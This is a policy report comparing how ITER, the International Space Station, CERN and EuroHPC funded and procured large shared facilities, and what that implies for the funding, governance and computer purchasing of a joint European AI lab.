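ITER found a second fault in the heat shields between the vessel and its magnets. Chlorine residues had cracked some of the cooling pipes, and the staff decided to assume that the problem affected all 23 kilometres of pipe. ITER's *Key components to be repaired* attributes the cracks mainly to a weakness in the design of the pipe attachment, which made it impossible to wash the residues away. Repairing the pipes inside the pit would have been extremely difficult, so ITER lifted out the module it had installed in May 2022 and took it apart. The staff expected this to cause a delay of about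 three years.

Shared manufacturing doesn't explain these faults very well. The European factories used the same welding techniques as Hyundai, and all nine sectors came out misshapen to some degree. A joint team from the central organisation and four domestic agencies was also coordinating the work, and had held 53 monthly meetings by April 2020. However, a Spanish company was going to weld the finished sectors together. The manufacturers would probably have had more reason to check the edges early if they had to do that welding themselves.

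The three-year delay also overlapped with a delay in Europe's sectors. Europe delivered its five sectors between about late 2024 and October 2026, so ITER couldn't have completed the vessel much earlier even if Korea's sectors had been perfect. But some of the European delay came from correcting the same fault in the factory.

### One design change, several agencies

Europe and Korea make the vessel wall, and India makes the shielding blocks that fit inside it. To move a support inside the wall, the central engineers need all three agencies to agree to new specifications and renegotiate with their manufacturers. If the Korean manufacturer can make the change at once but the European one needs six months, the engineers have to wait or accept two versions. Bigot described an almost endless exchange between the central team, the members and their suppliers, which had already cost tens of millions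 of euros by 2015. The Korean and European manufacturers had even adopted different tolerances.

Until 2015, the members who made the parts bore most of the cost of design changes, because each had promised to deliver its parts whatever they ended up costing. The European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017) explains that the central team was responsible for most design changes but bore little of their cost. It therefore had little financial reason to avoid them, while the members' agencies had good reason to resist. Europe also had to supply the main buildings, whose specifications changed whenever the equipment inside them did. By December 2015, Europe's agency estimated its overruns at more than €2 billion, though some of this came from stricter safety requirements after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

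Delays also made it harder for members to budget. In 2014, US estimates of the American contribution ranged from $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion, mostly because of different allowances for contingencies. The GAO, which audits the US government, found that the Department of Energy couldn't set a cost baseline, partly because the international schedule was unreliable. According to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014), the department thought a smaller request of $150 million for the next year was appropriate while ITER had no proper schedule. The head of the US project office warned that this amount would cause further delay.

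### The 2013 assessment and Bigot's reforms

ITER's founding treaty requires an outside assessment of its management every two years. The American consultants who carried out the 2013 assessment warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". They recommended replacing Director-General Osamu Motojima, cutting the number of senior managers and drawing up a realistic schedule. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011.

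This time the council approved reforms in response to every recommendation, at an extraordinary meeting in February 2014, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014). It chose Bigot that November, and he took office in March 2015, 13 months after the vote.

Bigot accepted the job on condition that he had full authority over the whole project. He set up a board where the central managers and the heads of the seven domestic agencies met at least once a month to settle disputes. Joint teams of 20 to 50 people took over technical problems that involved more than one agency. Bigot had two deputy Directors-General instead of seven. Previously, each member had supplied one, who ran a department and also represented that member. Nationality had affected other appointments too. Motojima said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best candidates. The council's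 chairman, Robert Iotti, replied that Motojima could have appointed them but hadn't always resisted the political pressure.

A reserve fund now spreads the cost of the central team's design changes among the members. Members pay into it in proportion to their shares, and the Director-General uses it to compensate the agencies affected. If a change costs Europe's agency €10 million, Europe now pays about €4.5 million of that through the fund, and each other member pays about €0.9 million. Because the money comes from the central budget, the Director-General also has a reason to avoid unnecessary changes. Bigot thought a fund like this should equal about 20% of manufacturing costs.

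The next outside assessment, in 2015, found that decisions and cooperation had improved and that ITER had met nearly all its construction milestones. But Bigot's authority didn't extend to the members' budgets. In November 2015 his team proposed a new schedule, and the council rejected it, partly because it ignored limits on what members could pay. The council didn't approve a schedule until a year later.

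### The 2024 schedule

Under the schedule approved in 2016, ITER was to produce its first plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place) in December 2025. Pietro Barabaschi, who succeeded Bigot in 2022, inherited the defective parts and began a review. World Nuclear News' *ITER delays revision of project's timeline* reports that he asked the council in 2023 to change the project's governance so that ITER could better control the quality of its suppliers' work. The council agreed to study the idea.

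In 2024, ITER moved the end of assembly from 2025 to 2035 and the end of the whole project from 2042 to 2059, according to Science|Business. Europe's agency expects the new schedule to require another €4.2 billion in contributions. The council was still discussing the schedule in November 2024, but ITER (2024) reports that work had followed it all year, so the lack of formal approval doesn't seem to have delayed assembly.

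ITER measures its progress with two ratios. The schedule performance index divides the value of the work completed by the value of the work planned by that date, and the cost performance index divides the same value by what the completed work cost. At the council's November 2025 meeting, ITER reported that both had been above 1.0 in 2024 and 2025, so the project was slightly ahead of schedule and under budget. The council praised its progress again in June 2026, though ITER (2026) gave no new values. On 26 November 2026, ITER finished lowering the seventh of the nine modules into place, about six months early. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the last two should follow by spring or the second quarter of 2027.

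These results compare ITER with its 2024 schedule. A project six months ahead of that schedule is still more than nine years behind the previous one. The new plan also changed what ITER will build before it starts operating, so the completion dates in the two schedules don't refer to exactly the same work.

### How much of the delay came from governance

Governance had more to do with ITER's first long postponement than with its second. In 2016 the council moved the first plasma from 2018 to 2025, after outside reviewers had spent years criticising slow decisions and weak leadership. But the European Commission also blamed the novelty of the components and a design that wasn't mature enough when members agreed on the 2010 schedule. A single owner would still have had to change that design, but it could have approved and funded each change without first getting seven governments to agree on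 who would pay.

The second postponement, in 2024, followed the defects, the pandemic and uncertainty caused by Russia's war in Ukraine. A company building the same reactor would have faced all of these. Pandemic travel restrictions kept ITER's inspector away from the pressure and leak tests on the first Korean sector, although those tests wouldn't have revealed the misshapen edges.

ITER also needed the French nuclear regulator's permission to continue assembly past a "hold point", and it still had questions to answer about this in 2023. Any owner building in France would have needed the regulator's consent. In 2026 the regulator saved time by agreeing to exempt the vessel from French rules on pressure equipment.

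The causes of ITER's delay overlapped, so it isn't possible to say how many of the lost years each one accounts for. The problems that most clearly came from sharing the work were the late tools, the fights over costs and the year spent agreeing on a schedule.

### Barter on the Space Station

The Space Station's partners also contribute mostly in kind, but each keeps what it builds. Their 1998 agreement commits them to exchanging as little money as possible and allows barter instead. For example, NASA launched Europe's Columbus laboratory on the Space Shuttle in return for two connecting modules. Canada earned a share of the research time by contributing a robotic arm. Governments could therefore spend most of their space budgets at home.

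Separate ownership also makes some design changes easier on the Space Station than at ITER. A partner can rearrange the inside of its own module without asking the others, as long as the docking ports and the connections for power, air and data stay the same. The sectors of ITER's vessel, by contrast, have to match along their whole edges.

But the partners still had to launch the modules in a particular order. Russia's Zvezda module was to provide the first living quarters and the engines that would keep the station in orbit. Its launch slipped from April 1998 to July 2000, mainly because the Russian government was short of money, though two Proton rocket failures in 1999 added to the delay. The first two modules were in orbit by December 1998, 19 months before Zvezda. The first long-term crew arrived less than four months after Zvezda's launch, so the missing module was almost certainly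 the main reason the station had stayed empty.

NASA had few ways to speed this up. It prepared a stopgap module with engines, but that module had no living quarters. Ordering a complete replacement would have taken years and cost NASA money that the partnership was meant to save. Barter can also make partners dependent on NASA. After NASA lost the Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, it grounded the remaining Shuttles for more than two years, and Europe's Columbus laboratory didn't reach orbit until February 2008.

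### Sharing out the work of an AI lab

In a joint AI project, members would most likely contribute computing time instead of reactor parts. EFAI's founding countries plan to contribute hours on their public machines. The lab's researchers would then depend on computers they didn't choose, with different chips, software and maintenance dates at each site. If a training run needed new networking software, every computing centre would have to install it, and each centre has other users to consider.

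Computing time is easier to replace than a vessel sector. Suppose four countries each provide a quarter of the chips for a three-month training run, and each has a 90% chance of being ready on the agreed date. All four are ready only 66% of the time, but at least three are ready 95% of the time. If the staff can start with three countries' chips, the run takes at most four months. This assumes they can spread the run over distant sites without losing much efficiency, which is difficult for the largest runs. ITER can't start with a sector missing, because a vessel with eight of its nine sectors can't hold a vacuum.

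The project would also have to define each contribution carefully. ITER's members promised particular parts and lost money when these became more expensive. Computing, by contrast, gets cheaper, so a country that promised a fixed number of GPU hours over five years could meet its obligation in the last year with old chips that cost very little. A promise to provide a certain number of operations by a certain date, on chips that meet a minimum standard, would protect the lab better.

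National quotas could do even more harm. If every member expects a senior post, as members did at ITER before 2015, the lab may be unable to hire the few people who have already led a large training run. If every member also expects contracts in proportion to its contribution, the lab can't easily buy all its chips from the best supplier, since most members don't make advanced chips. It could instead let members compete for buildings, cooling equipment and electricity, which many countries can supply, and buy the chips centrally with cash. If the lab asks a national computing centre to change its machines for a particular run, a fund like ITER's could pay for the work so the two sides don't have to argue about the bill first.

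<!-- Editor's note: no supplied page covers the Space Station's barter terms, the Zvezda and Columbus dates, the Proton failures or NASA's stopgap module. These come from general knowledge and need checking. No supplied page gives ITER performance indices for 2026; the latest published values cover 2024 and 2025. -->

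## Cash funding and a strong director: what CERN shows

CERN receives most of its funding in cash, whereas ITER receives most contributions as parts. CERN's own staff design the accelerators and buy what they need, under a Director-General who can make many decisions without asking the members.

### How CERN divides the bill

Under CERN's convention, the council sets each state's share every three years. The shares follow net national income at factor cost, roughly what a country's residents earn from work and capital, averaged over the latest three years with statistics. If member *i* has average income *Y<sub>i</sub>* and the members together owe *B*, member *i* pays

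*B* × *Y<sub>i</sub>* / (*Y*<sub>1</sub> + *Y*<sub>2</sub> + … + *Y<sub>N</sub>*).

Most of the inputs are public. According to CERN's *Scale of contributions for 2011*, staff took national incomes for 2007 to 2009 from the OECD and exchange rates from the Swiss National Bank, and had to estimate incomes only for Bulgaria and Romania.

The council can cap the percentage of a programme's cost that any state pays, and adjust a state's share for special circumstances such as low income per head. Any participating state can then block a change to the cap. States that join late also pay towards what the others have already built.

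For 2026, CERN gives Germany's share as 20.44134% of CHF 1,232,149,900, so Germany pays

0.2044134 × 1,232,149,900 ≈ CHF 251.9 million.

The financial rules in CERN (2017) require half of this to be paid by 10 February and the rest by 10 June. If the council capped every share at 18%, Germany would pay CHF 221.8 million, and the other members would have to cover the CHF 30.1 million shortfall.

A new project could use this scale. Six of EFAI's seven founding states belong to CERN (Luxembourg doesn't). If those six split a bill in proportion to their CERN shares, Germany would pay 39%, France 25% and Finland just over 2%. A project that included the United States would probably need a cap on shares, because the US would otherwise pay more than half in most plausible groups, given its income.

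The formula determines each member's share of the budget but not the total, and an AI lab's total would have to grow quickly. If CERN's budget tripled every year, as OpenAI's computing spending roughly has, Germany's contribution would reach CHF 2.3 billion in 2028. All the members' contributions for 2026 would cover about two weeks of Anthropic's recent spending on computing and infrastructure.

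Large contributors also have more say over the total budget than CERN's rule of one vote per state suggests. The Finance Committee, which includes every member state, advises the council on the budget. Under the terms of reference in CERN (2022), its recommendation needs the support of states that provide 70% of the contributions made by the members present. If every member is present, Germany and any one of Britain, France and Italy could together block it. The council can eventually vote without the recommendation, so large contributors can delay a decision but not veto it outright.

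### What pooled cash makes easier

To change a part, ITER's engineers have to go through the agency of the member that supplies it. At CERN, the engineers write the specification and the procurement service signs the contract, so the organisation that decides on the design also pays for any change to it.

A single buyer can also replace a supplier that fails. CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025* describes how a firm stopped work while assembling complex circuits for an upgrade of a large particle detector. CERN went directly to the firm's circuit-board supplier and found other companies to do the assembly. When a contract for cooling pipework ran late, CERN invited bids for extra capacity. Neither case required a government to give up work it had been promised.

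The Director-General can move money between activities within the approved budget. The 2017 rules require scientific or technical reasons for major shifts, and the Director-General must report them to the committee and the council but doesn't have to wait for consent. CERN's older financial protocol does require the committee's authority for transfers between the budget's general headings, so the founders of an AI lab should clearly state the director's power to move money in their own agreement. If a new training method needed more chips and fewer staff, a director with this power could move the money the same week.

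Work also continues if the members adopt a budget late. The Director-General can then spend a quarter of last year's operating costs each quarter and keep paying for approved multi-year projects. If a member pays late, CERN can take out a short-term loan. These rules would help an AI lab less, because if its needs had tripled since last year, last year's budget would cover only a third of them.

Groups of universities and institutes, however, build CERN's detectors largely with their own money, and can buy parts outside CERN's purchasing rules. CERN's record with pooled cash therefore comes mainly from building accelerators.

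### What the Director-General can decide

The table combines the convention and the 2017 rules with the higher purchasing thresholds that the council approved in June 2024, as Hartley reports in *Streamlined procurement now helps us all*. CERN keeps its current financial rules and its list of who may sign what behind a staff login, according to its *FAP official documents*, so some details may have changed.

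| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Moving money between activities | Director-General, who reports major shifts |
| Competitive contract up to CHF 1.5 million | Director-General's staff |
| Contract without competition, up to CHF 200,000 | Director-General's staff |
| Larger contract | Finance Committee, by simple majority |
| Price likely to end up more than 10% above the approved one | Finance Committee, unless an agreed price formula caused the rise |
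| Annual budget and rolling five-year plan | Council, after hearing the committee |
| Long-term loan | Council, after hearing the committee |
| Hiring and dismissing staff | Council, on the Director-General's recommendation, unless it has delegated this |

The Director-General has wide freedom within the budget but much less over large purchases. Purchases above CHF 1.5 million go to the committee, and that sum would buy roughly 20 chips at about €80,000 each, the price implied by CFG's estimate for an EU AI Factory. An AI lab would therefore have to take every serious computing purchase to the committee. CERN warns staff in training slides that this can add as much as 12 weeks, which is about the longest wait to expect if the committee met every three months.

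CERN has a much faster procedure for urgent contracts. If the committee's chair agrees that waiting would harm CERN, the staff email the proposal to the members, who have three working days to reply. Only those who reply count as voting, but a majority of members must take part. CERN reserves this procedure for exceptional cases, but an AI lab could make it the normal one for computing contracts.

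Even the thresholds took a long time to change. Hartley, who leads CERN's procurement department, says the old ones dated from 1965, although Swiss prices had since risen fivefold. Work on the reform began in 2022, and the council approved it two years later without a dissenting vote. An AI lab's founders should let any sums set in its rules rise automatically with the budget.

### National preference in purchasing

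CERN's members contribute cash, but they still want contracts for their own companies. Under its purchasing rules, CERN aims for both low costs and a "balanced industrial return". It measures this return with a coefficient, which is a country's share of CERN's purchases divided by its share of contributions over the past four years. If German firms won 15% of the purchases and Germany paid 20% of the contributions, its coefficient would be 0.75.

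CERN calls a country "poorly balanced" if its coefficient for supplies is below 1. *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (2025) lists 24 such countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom, and describes the advantage their firms have in contracts above CHF 100,000. Suppose a French firm makes the lowest bid, CHF 10 million, while a German firm bids 11.5 million and a Polish one 11.9 million. Because France is well balanced and both other bids are within 20% of the lowest, CERN offers the German firm the contract if it will match the French price. If it refuses, the Polish firm gets the same offer, and the French firm wins only if both decline.

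Under this rule, CERN pays no more than the lowest bid, but the rule adds a round of negotiation and gives firms from well-balanced countries less reason to bid. CERN can also split a contract among several firms from poorly balanced countries and exclude the lowest bidder. Since 2024, it has been able to limit some tenders to firms from the 12 members with the lowest coefficients, if there is enough competition. The policy seems to spread the work fairly well. By 2025, only Norway and Israel had a coefficient below 0.4, although more than half of the members remained below 1.

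Members expect less of CERN than ITER's members did, because none owns a particular part of the machine. An AI lab could also leave goods from non-member countries out of the coefficient, as CERN does. It could then buy chips made in Taiwan without upsetting the balance between its members, but most of its money might leave the member countries.

The full tendering procedure takes nine months on average, compared with three for the simpler price enquiry that CERN uses for contracts of up to CHF 400,000. In the earlier cluster example, a lab that could decide immediately needed only eight months to get its machines, train a model and test it. *Proposed changes to the Procurement Rules*, a presentation by Lara, CERN's head of procurement, called the procedures "lengthy and cumbersome" for fairly low-value contracts and noted that the number of bids had fallen. The 2024 reform allowed 65 purchases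 to skip the full procedure in 2025, saving about six months on each, but a computing cluster would be far too expensive to qualify.

CERN's rules allow purchases without competition when only one supplier can meet a need or when staff need to standardise on one product. A lab whose software ran only on one company's chips could combine this exception with the three-day vote and order within a week or two. But it would have a weak bargaining position, and members might object if this happened every year. It might do better to run one tender for a multi-year framework contract and order new chips under it as they appear. CERN already uses framework contracts for circuit boards and some metal parts.

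### Fast, or reliable at slow projects?

CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine first ran in 2008. In 2001, CERN's managers told the member states that the collider would cost substantially more than planned. CERN covered the gap partly by borrowing and by taking money from other research, and finished the collider later than intended.

Stable funding protects a project from cancellation but tends to turn extra costs into delays. If a machine costs *C* and the members provide *b* a year, it takes *C*/*b* years to pay for, so a 20% overrun extends a ten-year payment period to twelve years unless someone adds money.

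The fate of the Large Hadron Collider's American rival, the Superconducting Super Collider, shows what members gain from this stability. The US Congress cancelled the American project in 1993, and one rich government's change of mind was enough to end it (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because CERN could reuse an existing tunnel and its machine was much cheaper. But CERN's treaty and formula made it harder for any one member to stop the Large Hadron Collider by cutting its own budget.

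CERN has studied a successor to the Large Hadron Collider, the Future Circular Collider, for more than a decade. Canelli considers the scientific case clear but construction far from guaranteed. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) puts the cost at about €16 billion, roughly twelve years of all the members' contributions at the 2026 level. No Director-General could cover that by reallocating the existing budget, so the members would have to agree to pay more, as they would at any other organisation.

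CERN's record is therefore good evidence that a multinational lab can be reliable, but only weak evidence that it can move fast. CERN's managers can redirect money and replace suppliers quickly within an agreed budget, but they have never had to deliver a new machine every year. CERN takes longest to decide on large spending increases, and a frontier AI lab would need one every year.

### Whether CERN's conditions can be repeated

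The legal scholar Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, doubts that a "CERN for AI" would work. He argues that CERN began at an unusually good time for cooperation, just after the Second World War, among a small group of neighbouring countries with similar values. Its science has little commercial or military value, so the members could promise to publish everything and stay out of military work, and they had no revenue to fight over. Several closed their own physics laboratories and moved the staff and money to CERN. Frazier expects governments to hold back their best AI researchers, data and chips, because they see AI as important to their security and economies. He prefers a body that would regularly assess other people's research, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

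Hoos and Irgens, the computer scientists who want a European research centre for AI, see less difference between the conditions of CERN's founding and today's. They say CERN's founders wanted to stop European scientists from leaving for the United States and to gain expertise in atomic technology, which they considered essential for economic recovery and independence. Europe now has similar worries about AI. Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's success largely to features that a new treaty could copy, such as long-term public funding and independence from companies and individual governments.

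The funding formula and the Director-General's powers don't depend on the subject of the research. Finance ministries can divide a bill by national income whether it pays for magnets or chips, and a director can move money between projects in either case. Some of what Frazier admires has changed since CERN's early years. He is right that members have no guarantee of a fair return, but CERN now steers contracts towards countries that get too little. He also describes the Finance Committee as purely advisory, but it approves large contracts. CERN evidently kept its members together while giving them more control over purchases than he suggests.

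Frazier's objection is stronger on the size of contributions and the use of results. A treaty can set each government's share, but it can't make governments triple their payments or share a model that gives them a military advantage. EFAI's founding states have so far offered it mainly computing time. If they won't pool larger sums in cash, a director with the same powers as CERN's would have little money to allocate.

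<!-- Editor's note: no supplied page covers the Large Hadron Collider's approval in 1994, its 2001 cost increase and how CERN paid for it, its first run in 2008, its reuse of an existing tunnel, or the length of the Future Circular Collider study. These come from the remit and general knowledge and need checking. The conversions between Swiss francs, euros and dollars are approximate. -->

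## Public procurement and Europe's record in buying AI supercomputers

A joint AI project's largest purchase would be its computers. CERN's full tendering procedure takes nine months on average, but CERN has never bought a large AI cluster. The European Union has bought several AI supercomputers and is now trying to buy computing time on much larger ones, so its record is a better guide to how long a joint lab would wait for its computers.

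### How a public tender works

A tender begins with a specification, in which the buyer's staff describe what they need and how they will score the bids. For JUPITER, a European supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, the buyer's staff collected programs that scientists actually run and used them to compare the proposed designs. *Building JUPITER* (Herten, Badwaik and Bode, 2025) describes 16 of these programs and seven simpler tests. The team dropped four of the 16 programs before the purchase.

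The buyer then publishes a notice. In an open procedure, any qualified firm can bid, and the buyer can't negotiate. In a competitive dialogue, the buyer selects a few firms, discusses possible designs with them and then asks for final bids. This takes longer but suits a machine that nobody has built before. After scoring the bids, the buyer tells the losers and waits before signing the contract. This waiting period, called a standstill, lets the losers go to court while a judge can still stop the deal. Finally, the supplier delivers the machine, and the buyer tests it before accepting it.

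The EU's main procurement directive, from 2014, sets minimum periods for national authorities, and a separate directive sets the standstill. EU bodies instead follow the EU's Financial Regulation, which has similar rules.

| Step | Normal minimum | Minimum in urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Open procedure: time to bid | 35 days, or 30 for electronic bids | 15 days |
| Restricted procedure: time to apply, then time for selected firms to bid | 30 days, then 30 (25 for electronic bids) | 15 days, then 10 |
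| Competitive dialogue: time to apply | 30 days, with no set length for the dialogue | 30 days |
| Standstill before signing | 10 days after electronic notice to the losers, otherwise usually 15 | The same |

An electronic open tender could therefore take 40 days plus the time to score the bids. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputer buyer, usually gives bidders more than the minimum time. In early 2026 it gave firms 48 days to bid on an Austrian machine and 50 days for a Dutch one, according to EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of “AI:AT”* (2026) and its notice for the Dutch machine.

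The directive lets a buyer negotiate directly with one firm in an extreme emergency that the buyer could not have foreseen. An AI lab can easily foresee that it will need new chips every year, so this exception would rarely apply. A buyer can also skip the competition if, for technical reasons, only one firm can supply what it needs. Governments can exempt a contract to protect essential security interests, but only if no milder measure would be enough.

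International organisations can write their own purchasing rules because their treaties usually protect them from national law and courts, and the directive exempts purchases made under such rules. An AI lab with its own treaty could give firms ten days to bid. But CERN has the same freedom and is still slow, partly because its members want evidence that the competition was fair.

### Who pays for a EuroHPC machine and who owns it

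EuroHPC first invites national computing centres to offer a site, and its governing board chooses the hosts. In December 2021, EuroHPC opened the call that led to JUPITER. It selected Jülich the following June, together with four hosts for smaller machines (EuroHPC JU, 2022).

EuroHPC owns JUPITER, and Jülich operates it. EuroHPC agreed to pay half of the €273 million price, and the German research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each agreed to pay a quarter. The European and German sides divide the computing time according to what they invested (EuroHPC JU, *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed*, 2023). The total, including the data centre, electricity and other running costs, is about €500 million, according to heise online's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated*.

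Jülich's staff ran the tender with help from EuroHPC and the ministries, so the people who would operate the machine had a large say in choosing it. A single contract covered the whole computer, which avoided one of ITER's problems because no member had to supply a separate piece. But the data centre needed its own contract, which Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Next Milestone for JUPITER* (2024) announced in January 2024, almost four months after EuroHPC had ordered the computer.

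### JUPITER, from host to full speed

| Period | Step | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 – June 2022 | EuroHPC chooses a host | 6 months |
| June 2022 – January 2023 | EuroHPC and Jülich sign a hosting agreement and prepare the tender | 7 months |
| January – September 2023 | Competitive dialogue, bids and contract | 8½ months |
| October 2023 – September 2024 | Suppliers build the data centre | 12 months |
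| September 2024 – June 2025 | Installation, until JUPITER first appears in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers | 9 months |
| June – November 2025 | JUPITER reaches one exaflop, a billion billion calculations a second | 5 months |

JUPITER took 41 months to go from the choice of Jülich to full speed. The hosting agreement and preparations took about 17% of that time, the tender 21%, and building and installation 62%. The tender had not yet opened when EuroHPC and Jülich signed the hosting agreement in December 2022, but the European Commission still expected the machine to start operating in 2023, according to its *Hosting agreement signed for Europe's first exascale Supercomputer* (2022).

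The legal minimum periods explain little of the delay. A competitive dialogue must allow about 30 days for applications and ten for the standstill, but JUPITER's tender took more than eight months. Most of the remaining time presumably went to the dialogue and to comparing complicated designs, although there were only two bids. EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, Delivery, Installation and Hardware and Software Maintenance of JUPITER Exascale Supercomputer* (2023) gave losing bidders two months to appeal to the EU's General Court.

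It is harder to separate the effect of construction from that of chip supply. Jülich had a small test machine with 192 of the same Nvidia chips running in May 2024, four months before the data centre was in place. At least some chips were available early, so the building was probably the tighter constraint until September. Thousands more chips then had to arrive and work together, and the published dates don't show how long Jülich waited for them.

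JUPITER's second, smaller section is clearly late because of its chips. It is designed to use more than 2,600 European Rhea1 processors, which heise online did not expect to be available until 2026 or 2027. The main section, where AI models train, doesn't need them. If Jülich had made the whole machine depend on the European chip, as a government that wants to support its own industry might prefer, JUPITER could still be idle.

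JUPITER's chips were also well behind the best by the time it reached full speed. EuroHPC rates AI chips by their computing power relative to Nvidia's H100 from 2022, which scores 1. JUPITER has roughly 24,000 chips that each score about 1. Nvidia's GB300, which reached customers in 2025, scores 4.55, so about 5,300 of them would have matched JUPITER. Any buyer whose cluster takes two years to build has this problem, whether or not it had to hold a tender.

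Delays also continued after the machine was finished. In July 2026, TechCentral.ie's *Red tape and complex funding model leave Germany’s Jupiter supercomputer underused* (2026) reported, citing the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, that lengthy approval procedures had brought use by private companies to a halt. Technical faults and a shortage of specialists added to the problem. A joint lab that relies on members' public machines needs to settle access rules before the machines open, or it could spend months applying for time on computers its own members paid for.

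EuroHPC's second machine of this class, Alice Recoque, doesn't seem to be coming any faster. CEA's *Decision of EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2023) announced its French host in June 2023. According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), the computer should arrive in 2027, at least three and a half years after that announcement.

### Isambard-AI in Britain

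Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer for AI research, is a useful comparison because it uses the same Nvidia chips as JUPITER. The British government announced in September 2023 that the University of Bristol would host it. By November, the government had committed £225 million and named Hewlett Packard Enterprise as the supplier. A small first phase was running in spring 2024, and the full machine opened in July 2025.

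| | JUPITER | Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the main section | about 24,000 | 5,448 |
| From host to supplier | 15½ months | 2 months |
| From supplier to full operation | 25½ months | 20 months |
| Total | 41 months | 22 months |

Most of the difference comes from the period before the contract. JUPITER is more than four times as large as Isambard-AI, but it entered the world ranking about 20 months after its contract, which is how long Isambard-AI took to open. One government paid for Isambard-AI and didn't have to reach an agreement with a European body. But the two months may understate how long the British took before the contract, because they had probably agreed on a lot with Bristol and possible suppliers before they announced anything.

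Neither machine was built nearly as quickly as the fastest private projects. Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months in 2024. Simpler purchasing would help a joint lab, but the lab would also have to build much faster than either public project did.

### The AI gigafactories

The EU's gigafactories are closer than JUPITER to what a joint AI lab would need. Private consortia will build and run them, and public bodies will buy computing time there, but the EU and its member states don't plan to own them. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that the Commission expects private investors to provide €20 billion of the planned €30 billion.

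| Date | Step | Months since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The Commission announces the gigafactories | 0 |
| July 2025 | The Commission proposes a change to EuroHPC's founding law | 5 |
| January 2026 | EU governments adopt the change | 11 |
| February 2026 | Earliest planned date for the call for tenders | 12 |
| 30 July 2026 | EuroHPC opens the call | 17½ |
| 3 December 2026 | Bidding closes for the three large sites | 22 |
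| 4 February 2027 | Deadline for the four medium-sized sites | 24 |
| Mid-2028 | Expected start of operations | about 40 |

EuroHPC could not support gigafactories until the law changed. EU governments tried to save time by having the new law take effect the day after publication instead of 20 days after. The Council of the EU expected this, along with a written vote, to move the law's start date from 9 February to 20 January. The call opened more than five months after the earliest planned date.

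Arranging national funding probably caused much of that delay. The new law required states that wanted a gigafactory to commit funding before the call opened, and they had to sign a joint procurement agreement first. EuroHPC JU had considered February a realistic date for the signing. Eighteen EU countries eventually signed, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*.

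EuroHPC had tried to let budgets and bidding overlap by allowing a state that hadn't finished its 2026 budget to make a provisional commitment, as long as it confirmed the money six weeks before bids were due. It originally set the deadline for 12 November, then moved it to 3 December (EuroHPC JU, 2026). On 5 November it gave bidders for the medium-sized sites until February so that all states could complete their budget procedures. These bidders will have had 189 days, more than five times the normal legal minimum for an open tender. Anyone who had already submitted a bid, for a site of either size, had to resubmit it for technical reasons.

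It now looks optimistic to expect the AI gigafactories to be operating by mid-2028, the date in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the winners have up to 18 months after signing to start operating. If EuroHPC signs contracts for the large sites at the end of March 2027 and the builders use all the time allowed, those sites will open at the end of September 2028. The medium-sized sites would probably open a few months later.

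The sites may also start out smaller than the headlines suggest. Stan describes at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips at each site, but the tender gives capacity in H100-equivalents and has two phases.

| | Medium-sized site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| H100-equivalents after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
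| Maximum EU money for both phases | €500 million | €1 billion |

A medium-sized gigafactory could open with about as much computing power as JUPITER. Nvidia's newest system on EuroHPC's list, Vera Rubin, is rated at 7.26 per chip, so 3,400 of these chips would meet the minimum for opening. The minimum for a fully expanded large site is only about 13,800. EuroHPC scores larger proposals higher but won't pay more for them.

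The expansion depends on money that the EU doesn't have yet. Only about €1 billion of its contribution is firm, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), and the rest must come from the seven-year budget that starts in 2028. The builders then have up to another year to install the remaining chips.

About four years separate the first H100s from Vera Rubin, so on EuroHPC's scale the best chip has become about 64% more powerful each year:

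7.26<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 1.64.

If this continued for the 40 months between the announcement and mid-2028, the best chip would become about five times as powerful. Nvidia releases a new generation or major upgrade roughly once a year, so at least three would appear in that time. Buyers can still choose a recent chip if they order late, and the tender rewards those who do. But a fixed target loses value as the world's AI computing capacity grows. If that capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 25 times larger after 40 months, and a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would account for a correspondingly smaller share.

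Tender law accounted for only a small part of the 17½ months before the call opened. The Commission spent five months preparing its proposal, governments and the European Parliament took six to agree on it, and arranging the joint purchase and national funding took another six. A joint AI project with its own purchasing powers and funding already in hand could have avoided most of this delay.

### What tender rules are good for

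Competition can lower the price, and public criteria make it harder for an official to steer a contract to a friend. EuroHPC's rules also let it reject a suspiciously low bid from a firm that may hope to raise its price later. These protections matter more as contracts grow. A gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, so even a 5% saving would be worth at least €200 million.

The saving may be smaller for AI clusters than for ordinary goods. JUPITER attracted only two bids, and most leading AI chips come from a few American designers, above all Nvidia. Bidders can compete on assembly, cooling, electricity and service, but they have little influence over Nvidia's prices. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports that the EU has tried to secure supplies separately through letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm.

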